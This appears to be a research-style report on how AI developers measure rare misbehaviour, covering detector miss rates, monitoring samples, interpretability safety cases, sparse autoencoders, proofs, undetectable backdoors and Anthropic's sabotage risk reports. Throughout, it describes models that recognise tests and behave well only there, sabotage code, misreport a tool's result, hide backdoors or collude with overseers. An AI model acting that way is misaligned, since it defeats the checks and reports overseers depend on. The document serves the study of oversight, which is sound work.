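Engineers have tried a similar idea with software, asking separate teams to write versions of one program and letting the versions vote. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the best-known test, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

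Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose two detectors each miss 41% of lies in the same difficult tenth of cases and 1% of the rest, or 5% overall. If their misses were independent, 0.25% of lies would get past both, but 1.7% do, nearly seven times as many. A lie told by reflex, which may leave little trace anywhere in the model, could be a hard case for every probe.

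Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using different versions still gives some gain in reliability over a single version. But a developer has to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes a very long time when failures are rare. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for a century and would probably never see a joint failure.

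### The rule of three

A perfect test record also has limits. If a detector misses a share p of lies, the probability that it catches all of n independent lies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The same arithmetic gave Gao's minimum of 299 harmless cases for setting a threshold.

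| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Tests needed, with no failures | Time to check them, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 250,000 hours |

The test cases a developer needs depend on the claim. Putting an upper limit on a miss rate requires known lies. To show directly that a coding assistant misreports its results in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions, the developer needs about 30,000 sessions that somebody has checked thoroughly enough to find any misreporting.

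One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Retraining the detector on the lie it missed does not justify counting the earlier tests as passes, because the retrained detector may have new faults. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about software repairs. They see no way to gain confidence that a repair did no harm except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

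### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from its most critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no relevant knowledge and watches a program run for t hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another t. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs could shorten the testing, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on those beliefs. An engineer who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, must essentially hold that belief before testing starts.

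Butler and Finelli reach a similar result for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would take 1.14 million years to produce its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years.

Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. This was less than a fourfold improvement, but it took nearly 12 times as much total testing. A developer who trains away each kind of misbehaviour as it appears should expect the same diminishing returns.

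Language models are easier to test than aircraft software in one respect, because developers can run thousands of copies at once. Three million short sessions are well within reach. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system which receives one input a month would take only 16 days if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. But they add that somebody must also determine whether each answer is correct. This checking is the bottleneck for a language model, since 250,000 hours of it is about 125 years of full-time work.

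Butler and Finelli see only two alternatives, requiring less reliability or giving up on measuring it by experiment, and they like neither. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. They recommend simple designs, small changes from one trusted version to the next, and separate safety mechanisms. They cite draft guidance for Britain's nuclear industry, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it did in tests. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that engineers can use formal proof only on systems designed to allow it.

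A developer who adopted the nuclear rule would never assume that a detector's miss rate is below 0.01%. Current probes have much higher miss rates, so this limit does not matter yet.

### When tests do not resemble use

All these bounds assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the model will handle in use. Littlewood and Strigini say that getting such a sample is difficult but sometimes possible for software, and stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment. In 1993 they knew of no way to convert a reliability estimate for one environment into an estimate for another.

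New kinds of task can break the assumption. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained for long-running tasks. Even limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's evaluations had missed, and the company paused access to the model.

A model that recognises tests breaks the assumption more systematically. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real sessions, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in them. It then misbehaves in only 0.2% of tests. A developer who ran 300 tests would have a 55% chance of seeing no failures. If that happened, the developer would conclude, with supposedly 95% confidence, that the rate was below 1%. More tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident in a figure that was still wrong.

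Tests can also be less independent than they look. Three hundred versions of one blackmail scenario, with different names and companies, may reveal little more about other situations than ten versions would.

### Sampling what the detector cleared

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by checking real traffic after release. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with activation probes and also sends a random share of unflagged activity for further review.

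Suppose a detector clears a million steps in a month. Reviewers check a random sample of 50,000 and find no bad ones. By the rule of three, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate of bad steps among those cleared is at most 3/50,000, so the million could contain up to 60. If the reviewers recognise only 80% of the bad steps they see, the limit is 60/0.8, or 75. At five minutes a step, the review takes about 4,200 hours.

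The developer can convert the limit of 75 undetected steps into a maximum miss rate by adding the bad steps that the detector caught. If reviewers confirmed 200 bad steps from that month's alarms, there were at most 275 in total, and the miss rate is at most 27%. If they confirmed only 20, the miss rate could be as high as 79%. When misbehaviour is rarer, a clean sample puts a looser limit on the miss rate, although the limit of 75 undetected steps still holds.

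A sample that contains bad steps is more informative. In the earlier example of a busy platform, the detector caught 19 bad steps and missed 81. A random 5% of the cleared steps would contain about four of the missed ones. If the reviewers recognised all four, the developer would estimate 80 missed steps, with a 95% interval of roughly 22 to 205, and a miss rate between 54% and 92%. That range is wide, but even at its lower end the detector missed more bad steps than it caught.

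The sample has to be random. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. Searching those conversations is a good way to find problems, but their share of bad cases would overstate the share in all traffic. Even a random sample describes only the month it came from, so a developer needs a new one when the model or its users change.

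The reviewers' 80% recognition rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. The developer can estimate it by slipping known bad steps into the sample. These should be steps the detector missed, because they may be harder for reviewers to recognise too. If reviewers recognise 80% of bad steps in general but only 40% of those the detector missed, the limit is 150 rather than 75. If a denial reads the same whether or not it is a lie, reviewers who have only the text may recognise none of these lies, and then a clean sample of any size puts no limit on how many got through.

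## Inspecting the whole model for dangerous mechanisms

Every measurement so far depends on inputs that somebody tried or that users happened to send. Audits, tests on model organisms and samples of real traffic all miss a behaviour that appears only on other inputs. But the weights determine what a model does on every possible input, so researchers have looked for ways to examine the model itself. One approach is to list all the concepts the model uses and check that none is dangerous. Another is to calculate from the weights how often the model can go wrong.

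### From a list of features to a safety case

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who co-founded Anthropic, set out the first approach with colleagues in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They suggested that researchers could become confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive someone, by listing all its features and checking each one. This approach is called enumerative safety. It works only if the list is complete, because any missing feature could be dangerous.

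Any capable model would fail the check if it were applied literally. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and found features related to lying, power-seeking and biological weapons. A model needs a concept of lying to follow a detective story or warn a user about a scam. The team cautioned against reading much into the existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A developer therefore also needs to know when a feature is active.

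Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic, built a hypothetical safety case on this basis in 2024. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* concerns models capable enough to contribute to a catastrophe, which might also sabotage the tests meant to show that they are safe. (ASL-4 is a risk level in Anthropic's safety policy.) One of the three sketches relies on interpretability. Its argument has five steps:

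1. **Find the features of concern.** A feature of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in normal use. A feature of medium concern, such as deception, is a problem only in some contexts.
2. **Monitor them in use.** The developer tracks these features both inside and outside the company, and an alarm leads to a detailed analysis of the session.
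3. **Roll back.** If features of high concern are active more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.
4. **Look for test-dependent behaviour.** Researchers strengthen or suppress features to find out whether the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested.
5. **Validate the whole method.** A red team trains a model to misbehave in a specific context, and a blue team tries to catch it with the same tools.

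If every step holds, the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without setting off the monitor. The developer must also keep these features out of the training objective, because training against them could teach the model to misbehave without activating them.

The rollback rule requires an extremely low false-positive rate. Suppose a platform handles ten million sessions and the rule allows five activations. A harmless model has a 95% chance of staying within that limit only if false activations occur in no more than about one session in 3.8 million. A probe with a 1% false-positive rate would raise 100,000 false alarms over the same ten million sessions.

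Grosse wrote the case as if the research it needs had already succeeded, and stated that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". Anthropic later worked through a real case in its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the real deployment exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

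### Finding a feature that almost never fires

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who had worked on deception probes, questioned the first step. By definition, a feature of high concern almost never occurs in normal use, so a sparse autoencoder trained on normal use may never learn it. He suggested four other sources of examples, but each works only if the feature carries over to the model in actual use.

| Source of examples | Difficulty |
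|---|---|
| The model before its safety training | The features may have changed during that training |
| Transcripts of harmful behaviour from elsewhere | The model may represent its own misbehaviour differently |
| The model when instructed to misbehave | A safe model should refuse to do the worst things even when told to |
| The model with its activations altered | It is unclear how to apply the resulting features to the unaltered model |

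Features of medium concern are easier to study because models also lie in harmless settings, such as when a model plays a shady car salesman or bluffs in a party game. A deception feature learned from such cases might also be active when the model assures a user that sabotaged code is safe. Goldowsky-Dill wanted researchers to test this and to work through specific threats, such as a model that hides a security hole in the software that runs it, or an overseer that colludes with the model it monitors. He thought they could gather enough evidence to consider it likely that the feature would also be active in dangerous cases, but would struggle to become highly confident.

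Grosse agreed that finding the features was an open problem and might be impossible. He suggested that a combination of features might work even if no single feature did. For example, the monitor could raise an alarm when a feature for a harmful plan is active and features for attributing the thought to a fictional character are not. That would reduce false alarms from novels, but the monitor would also miss a model that planned sabotage while playing a character. He had no fixed view on where realistic model organisms would come from.

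### Whether sabotage requires the feature

The sketch's conclusion depends on the strong claim that sabotage cannot happen unless one of the known features is active. One critic understood the evidence for this claim to come from suppression experiments, in which researchers switch off a feature in a model organism and see whether the sabotage stops. If it does, the feature probably contributed to the sabotage in that model. A different model could combine other features or use a mechanism that matches no feature on the list. The critic expected the evidence to weaken as models became more capable, because they would have more ways to commit sabotage. The desperation experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 support this concern on a small scale, since some cheating continued when the researchers suppressed the state that had caused most of it.

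If researchers found a single feature that was necessary for sabotage in every one of a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, with very little tuning on those cases, another participant would be at least 80% confident that it would catch a given attempt in real use. Catching four attempts in five would cut the risk from a deployment fivefold, which is a substantial improvement but far from certification. The participant doubted that anyone would find such a feature and worried that it would raise too many false alarms.

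The number of organisms matters as well, and the sketch had only three. Another commenter guessed that after three successes, the monitoring would still have about a one-in-three chance of failing completely in real use. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past successes gives one in five.

### How much of the model is enough?

Neel Nanda's doubt about proving a negative applies to the whole approach. Someone who searches a model for a mechanism of deception and finds none has to explain why the search could not have missed it. Nanda asked whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. He suspected that models consist of some clean structure plus a "long tail" of odd rules, special cases and half-learned habits. He guessed that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but he could not be sure.

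The meaning of any such percentage also depends on what researchers count. Suppose 99.99% means that they can correctly explain the model's choice of token 9,999 times in 10,000. If an agent wrote a billion tokens, they would still be unable to correctly explain about 100,000 of them, and a damaging change to a program may need only a few dozen tokens.

One reply to Nanda was that researchers who understand 99.9% of the model don't have to search the rest. They can build a system from only the part they understand and run it instead of the original. Any mechanism for deception in the remaining 0.1% would then have no effect, and the reduced system might still be capable enough to do research or oversee other models.

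Nanda answered that the reduced system could still contain things nobody understood. When a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation, it gives each feature an exact strength. A feature labelled "software tests" might have a strength of 3.17 in one case and 3.42 in another, and later layers could use that difference for something the label does not mention. Some labels will also be wrong. Nanda said a stricter definition of understanding might solve this, but he would still worry about what could emerge from combining many pieces that each made sense alone. His main objection was practical, since he doubted that anyone could reach 99.9%.

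The evidence supports him on that. Another researcher in the same 2025 discussion knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested something close to the proposed substitution, replacing activations at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A developer who ran only the understood part would release a considerably weaker model.

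### What feature lists leave out

Templeton and colleagues give the clearest evidence of how incomplete a large list of features can be. They trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Many features were also "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

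| Features in the list | Share that were dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Making the list 32 times longer therefore increased the number of live features only about elevenfold. The team expected better training methods to reduce the waste. But a feature of high concern can also look dead in such a sample. If a feature is active once in 100 million tokens on average, there is a 90% chance that it will not be active anywhere in a sample of ten million, so an inspector who discarded every dead feature would probably discard it too.

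Even the longest list of features had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that a list would need roughly a billion live features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. An AI covering up its own sabotage is probably at least that rare in ordinary text.

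Even a listed feature may stay inactive when its concept is present. The team tested specificity, or how often a concept is present when its feature is active, by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of several features. Strong activations almost always matched the description. The team found it harder to measure sensitivity, or how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present. Sensitivity determines the miss rate, so it matters to a developer who treats an inactive feature as evidence that the concept is absent.

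One reason for low sensitivity is that a general feature often splits into several specific ones as the list grows. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) found features that seemed to represent words beginning with a given letter but stayed inactive on certain words, because features for those particular words represented the first letter instead. Similarly, a list might contain a convincing feature for deception that stays inactive when a model lies about a failed test, because a narrower feature for test reports represents the deception instead. The inspector would have to find and correctly label the narrower feature.

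Labelling the 11.7 million live features at a minute each would take about 196,000 hours, which may be feasible. Nanda has raised the possibility that large numbers of AI researchers could inspect every feature in detail. That could remove the bottleneck in reading the list, but it would not reveal features missing from the list.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, with discouraging results. The team had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. The team gave the work lower priority in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the approximation error shows "no signs of going away", but still calls the autoencoders a powerful tool for discovering things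 nobody thought to look for. Such discovery needs only one good feature, not the full set that enumerative safety requires.

A more basic question is whether the listed features are the ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real language models, the team then compared normal autoencoders with versions in which parts that are usually learned were left at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and the results were similarly close on two practical tasks. A readable list of features that reconstructs activations fairly well may therefore bear little relation to the model's own concepts.

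### Reading single neurons

A learned list is only an approximation, but each model already has a complete set of parts, its neurons. Every layer has a block called an MLP, which contains thousands of them. Each neuron computes one number from the current activation, multiplies a fixed direction by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. These contributions add up exactly to the block's output, so there is no reconstruction error and nothing to train.

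Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because the same neuron would respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model made sense, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

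Two studies from November 2026 support part of this for language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, two inputs that look unrelated if one ignores what the neuron adds. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

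In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity. A judge model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the team removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back values guessed from the description. For strong activations, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

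These results are better than most people in the field expected, but a developer would still have trouble using them to rule anything out. The descriptions work best when a neuron is strongly active. When the team removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that they seldom matter. But that average, taken over ordinary text, would barely change even if the weak activations were essential to something the model does once in a million sessions. Neurons can also have rare second roles. Tigges and colleagues describe one that mostly concerns Colorado but occasionally tornadoes.

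A list of individual neurons also omits what they do in combination. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. Those neurons were mostly readable and related to the fact, which is encouraging if you know which fact to look for. But if a plan to deceive is spread across hundreds of neurons, each might have an innocent description. Neurons also account only for the MLP blocks, so the attention heads, which move information between tokens, need a separate explanation.

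The most practical uses so far are narrower. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers chose neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than trained classifiers. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The researchers also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who had only asked those models questions could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

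Researchers disagree about whether this progress revives enumerative safety. Before the neuron results appeared, Nanda told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead. Cammarata thinks the outlook may be far better than people feared, but presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if that hypothesis is right, someone would still have to show that a set of readable parts cannot combine into a dangerous mechanism.

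### Proving a bound from the weights

A proof would avoid the question of whether an inspector overlooked something. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each model read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The team wanted to prove statements of the form

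accuracy ≥ b

where b is a figure that a program calculates from the weights, together with a mathematical argument that the program can never return a figure that is too high.

The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the model works, and it is infeasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no computation. A useful proof must be short, meaning it takes little computation, and tight, meaning b is close to the true accuracy.

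Understanding how the model works makes a shorter proof possible. These models gave most of their attention to the largest number and then copied it to the output, so the team could group inputs and check only the worst case in each group. For one family of proofs, they only had to consider inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last, and one other), which cut the work to on the order of 64³, or about 262,000, cases.

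A shorter proof can fail to confirm answers that are correct. Suppose that, for some group of inputs, the model's main mechanism gives the right answer a lead of 5 points over any other. Three small, unexplained effects can each reduce that lead by up to 2 points. The proof has to allow for all three at their worst, a total of 6 points, so it cannot guarantee a correct answer for any input in the group. The model may still answer every input correctly if no real input produces all three worst cases together.

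Across 151 models and 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs gave looser bounds and that proofs based on a more faithful understanding of the model gave tighter ones. The main obstacle was that small unexplained errors accumulated. A proof must assume that these errors all add up in the worst direction, and a large language model has far more of them.

*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to other small networks, which had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The proof ran three times faster than checking every input and established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network had seemed convincing but gave no useful bound. Proofs are therefore a demanding test of whether an explanation is complete, even where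 they are far from certifying a model.

Even if the method worked on large models, an accuracy of at least 95% would allow any behaviour on the other 5% of inputs, so ruling out rare sabotage would require a much tighter bound. The developer would also have to define the misbehaviour mathematically. It is easy to define "the largest of four numbers" this way, but very hard to define a knowing falsehood, because that depends on what the model believes.

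### Estimating the chance of a rare output

The Alignment Research Center has pursued estimates instead of proofs, which is a less demanding goal. An estimate can treat unexplained effects as random rather than assuming the worst. If the three effects in the invented example are independent and each is typically about 2 in size, their combined size is typically √12, or about 3.5, which is less than the lead of 5. The estimate would therefore credit the model with most of the group. It would be wrong if something in the model, such as a hidden mechanism, made the effects push in the same direction.

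Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested such estimates on small transformers with one, two or four layers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The task was to estimate how often each model would rank a particular token first when its inputs came from a precisely defined random source. The true probabilities ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The researchers measured these by running more than four billion samples, then gave each method only enough computing power for about 65,000.

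Ordinary sampling is almost useless at that budget because 65,000 samples have less than a 1% chance of including an output that occurs once in ten million inputs. Wu and Hilton compared two alternatives.

The first method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the output more likely and then corrects for the search. If it draws such inputs 100,000 times more often than they naturally occur, and the output appears in about one sample in 100, dividing by 100,000 gives the original probability of one in ten million. The second method extrapolates from ordinary samples. For each sample, researchers record how far the token's score falls short of the highest score. If the shortfall follows a bell curve with an average of 10 points and a standard deviation of 2, the token comes first only when the shortfall is at least five standard deviations below average, which happens about three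 times in ten million. This method can give an estimate even if the output never appears in the samples.

Importance sampling and extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling works only if its search finds some of the inputs that produce the output. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret password, the search will probably fail and the estimate will be close to zero. Extrapolation does not need an example, which makes it more attractive for hidden behaviour, but it depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve where there is no data. A password check could also leave the scores on ordinary inputs unchanged, in which case the curve would not reflect it.

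Neither method gives a guaranteed limit, unlike the rule of three, which holds whenever the tests are a fair sample. Both methods also need a precise description of the inputs, and no developer has one for the inputs next year's users will send. Finally, a program must be able to recognise the misbehaviour in the output, which is possible when the misbehaviour is producing a specific next token but not when it is an agent sabotaging its task.

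The Alignment Research Center has since focused on the more basic goal of using a model's structure to make estimates at least as accurate as those from random sampling with the same amount of computation. In early 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models trained on simple tasks, as a challenge to other researchers. Each model has fewer than 1,500 parameters, while leading language models have many billions. The center had explained some of the smallest models, but not one with 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

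### Behaviour that no inspection can find

Some hidden behaviour may be impossible to find by inspecting the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls the training of certain simple networks can give them a hidden behaviour that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights.

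The theorem rules out an efficient inspection that works on every possible model, so any certificate based on the weights must also rely on an assumption about where the model came from. This limit matters most to a company that downloads a model from a source it does not trust. A developer that trained its own model and can account for the data and people involved has separate evidence that nobody planted a dangerous mechanism.

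The proof requires somebody to construct such behaviour deliberately and covers much simpler networks than a language model, so the theorem does not imply that ordinary training produces it. The theorem also does not supply the missing step in Haralambiev's argument about probes, which assumed that a misaligned model's weights would scramble the relevant computation beyond recovery. Ordinary training has no known tendency to do that, and the many model organisms whose faults left readable traces are mild evidence against it. For an ordinarily trained model, the incomplete feature lists and loose bounds are the more immediate reasons why an inspection that finds no dangerous mechanism cannot rule one out.

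## Using internal readings in release decisions and rechecking them

Nobody can yet inspect a whole language model for dangerous mechanisms, so developers rely on partial evidence when deciding whether to release one. They combine internal readings with behavioural tests, monitoring and what they know about the model's training. Anthropic's risk reports are detailed enough to show how much the internal readings contributed.

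### Internal evidence in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, put the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage at "very low but not negligible". Much of its argument concerns coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues a bad goal across many situations and tries to hide it. Context-dependent misalignment, by contrast, appears only in certain situations.

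| Evidence | What Anthropic found | Limit that Anthropic acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | No warning signs of coherent bad goals | Applies only to new models that resemble the old ones |
| Behavioural tests and early use | Some overeager and deceptive acts, but no dangerous coherent goal | Untested situations could bring out other behaviour |
| Internal investigation | No evidence of a dangerous coherent goal | Unlikely to catch misalignment that was inactive in the contexts studied |
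| Tests of covert sabotage | Success at a secret side task in 18% of attempts | Not strong evidence, and no fine-tuning to bring out the model's full ability |
| Monitoring inside Anthropic | Likely to detect a model that made many sabotage attempts | Did not cover all internal use, or any outside customers |

Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on the internal investigation, working partly by hand and partly with AI agents. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that the researchers would have caught a coherent bad goal that was active in many contexts. But the company said it did not understand the model's internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict by studying the model in isolation. It compared the problem to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in a person.

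Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* covers a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company again found no coherent bad goal and considered three possible explanations: the model had no such goal, it had hidden one, or the tests had never brought one out.

Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to be hiding anything deliberately, mainly because it had done badly on tests of keeping secrets. When told never to reveal a password, for example, all recent Claude models eventually gave it away in long conversations. Internal readings were therefore only a small part of the evidence against concealment. They will have to matter more as models get better at keeping secrets, and there are early signs that models are improving. In sabotage tests where the model wrote long reasoning, it completed a secret task undetected about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models had almost never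 managed it.

The third explanation is harder to dismiss. Anthropic trained a model organism that inserted bugs into code only after it had worked across several contexts with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit did not detect this behaviour, but its monitoring of the model's actions did. Similarly, the most worrying behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview was discovered when staff used the model for complex work, not in the evaluation suite.

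Both reports list pathways to disaster and grade each reason for thinking a pathway is unlikely as strong, moderate or weak. One reason is that the model probably has no tendency to attempt the sabotage, a judgement based partly on the internal investigation. In February, Anthropic graded this reason strong for three pathways and moderate for five. In April, it graded no reason strong for any pathway.

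Outsiders examined parts of the April evidence. According to Anthropic, a staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the company's monitoring and found several new ones, none as severe as those the company already knew about. Another outside group gave an early version of Mythos Preview a research project that contained small acts of sabotage, and the model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. These exercises tested the text monitors and the model's behavior, so they do not independently check the internal readings.

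### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

One tool in the Opus 4.6 investigation was the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short English descriptions. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described what they found with it and how they checked the findings.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, and often before any plausible clue had appeared in the prompt. The team suspected that some training data paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language, and they then found such data. This is the strongest corroboration in the audit because the evidence came from outside the model.

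A second case was closer to deception. A user asked Opus 4.6 to compute a sum with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the team had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer, and referred to deception only at the token where it misreported the tool's result. The team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

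The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, already active as the model read the question, contributed more to the answer than a feature for the tool's 92. That supports the account of where the answer came from. The conclusion that there was no plan to deceive is weaker, because it rests on a negative reading from a method whose miss rate nobody knows.

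The audit's main safety finding was the unspoken test awareness described in the first section. The team checked it with three comparisons in which the model's belief that it was being tested should differ. The first compared evaluations with real use. Signs of awareness were rare in real coding sessions, and the two sessions that showed them were discussions of how to design evaluations.

In the second comparison, the team took a direction associated with being tested and either added it to the model's activations or subtracted it from them, at a tenth of the typical size of an activation. In all six evaluations, measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. This shows that the tool responds to that direction, but it is less informative about beliefs that arise naturally, because the researchers had put the signal there.

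The third comparison avoids that objection because it changed only the prompts. The team rewrote 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

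Taken together, the comparisons are good evidence that the tool can detect unspoken awareness. They do not establish how often it misses that awareness.

The tool's descriptions also contain made-up details. When the model had read only a request for a couplet, some descriptions quoted an introductory line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that did not exist. Such errors remained common throughout the tool's training. The network that writes the descriptions is a language model, so it might also infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. It might be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

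The choice of layer also matters. In a test on a model organism with a hidden objective, a tool trained just before the middle layer revealed the idea behind the model's odd habits. Output from a tool trained two thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but never that idea. The team's main tool for Opus 4.6 read a layer about two thirds of the way through. The best layer may differ between the two models, but an auditor who reads only one layer could miss a goal that is readable at another. Reading every token is also impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens, and audits often involve longer ones.

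### When the model suspects a test

Test awareness matters because a developer wants to predict a model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model can consider the possibility without believing it, and might behave identically either way. But suppose a developer runs 300 tests with no failures and decides to trust only those in which the model never considered the possibility. At AISI's rate, about 12 tests would be left. With 95% confidence, 300 tests without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 1%, but 12 would rule out only a rate above 22%.

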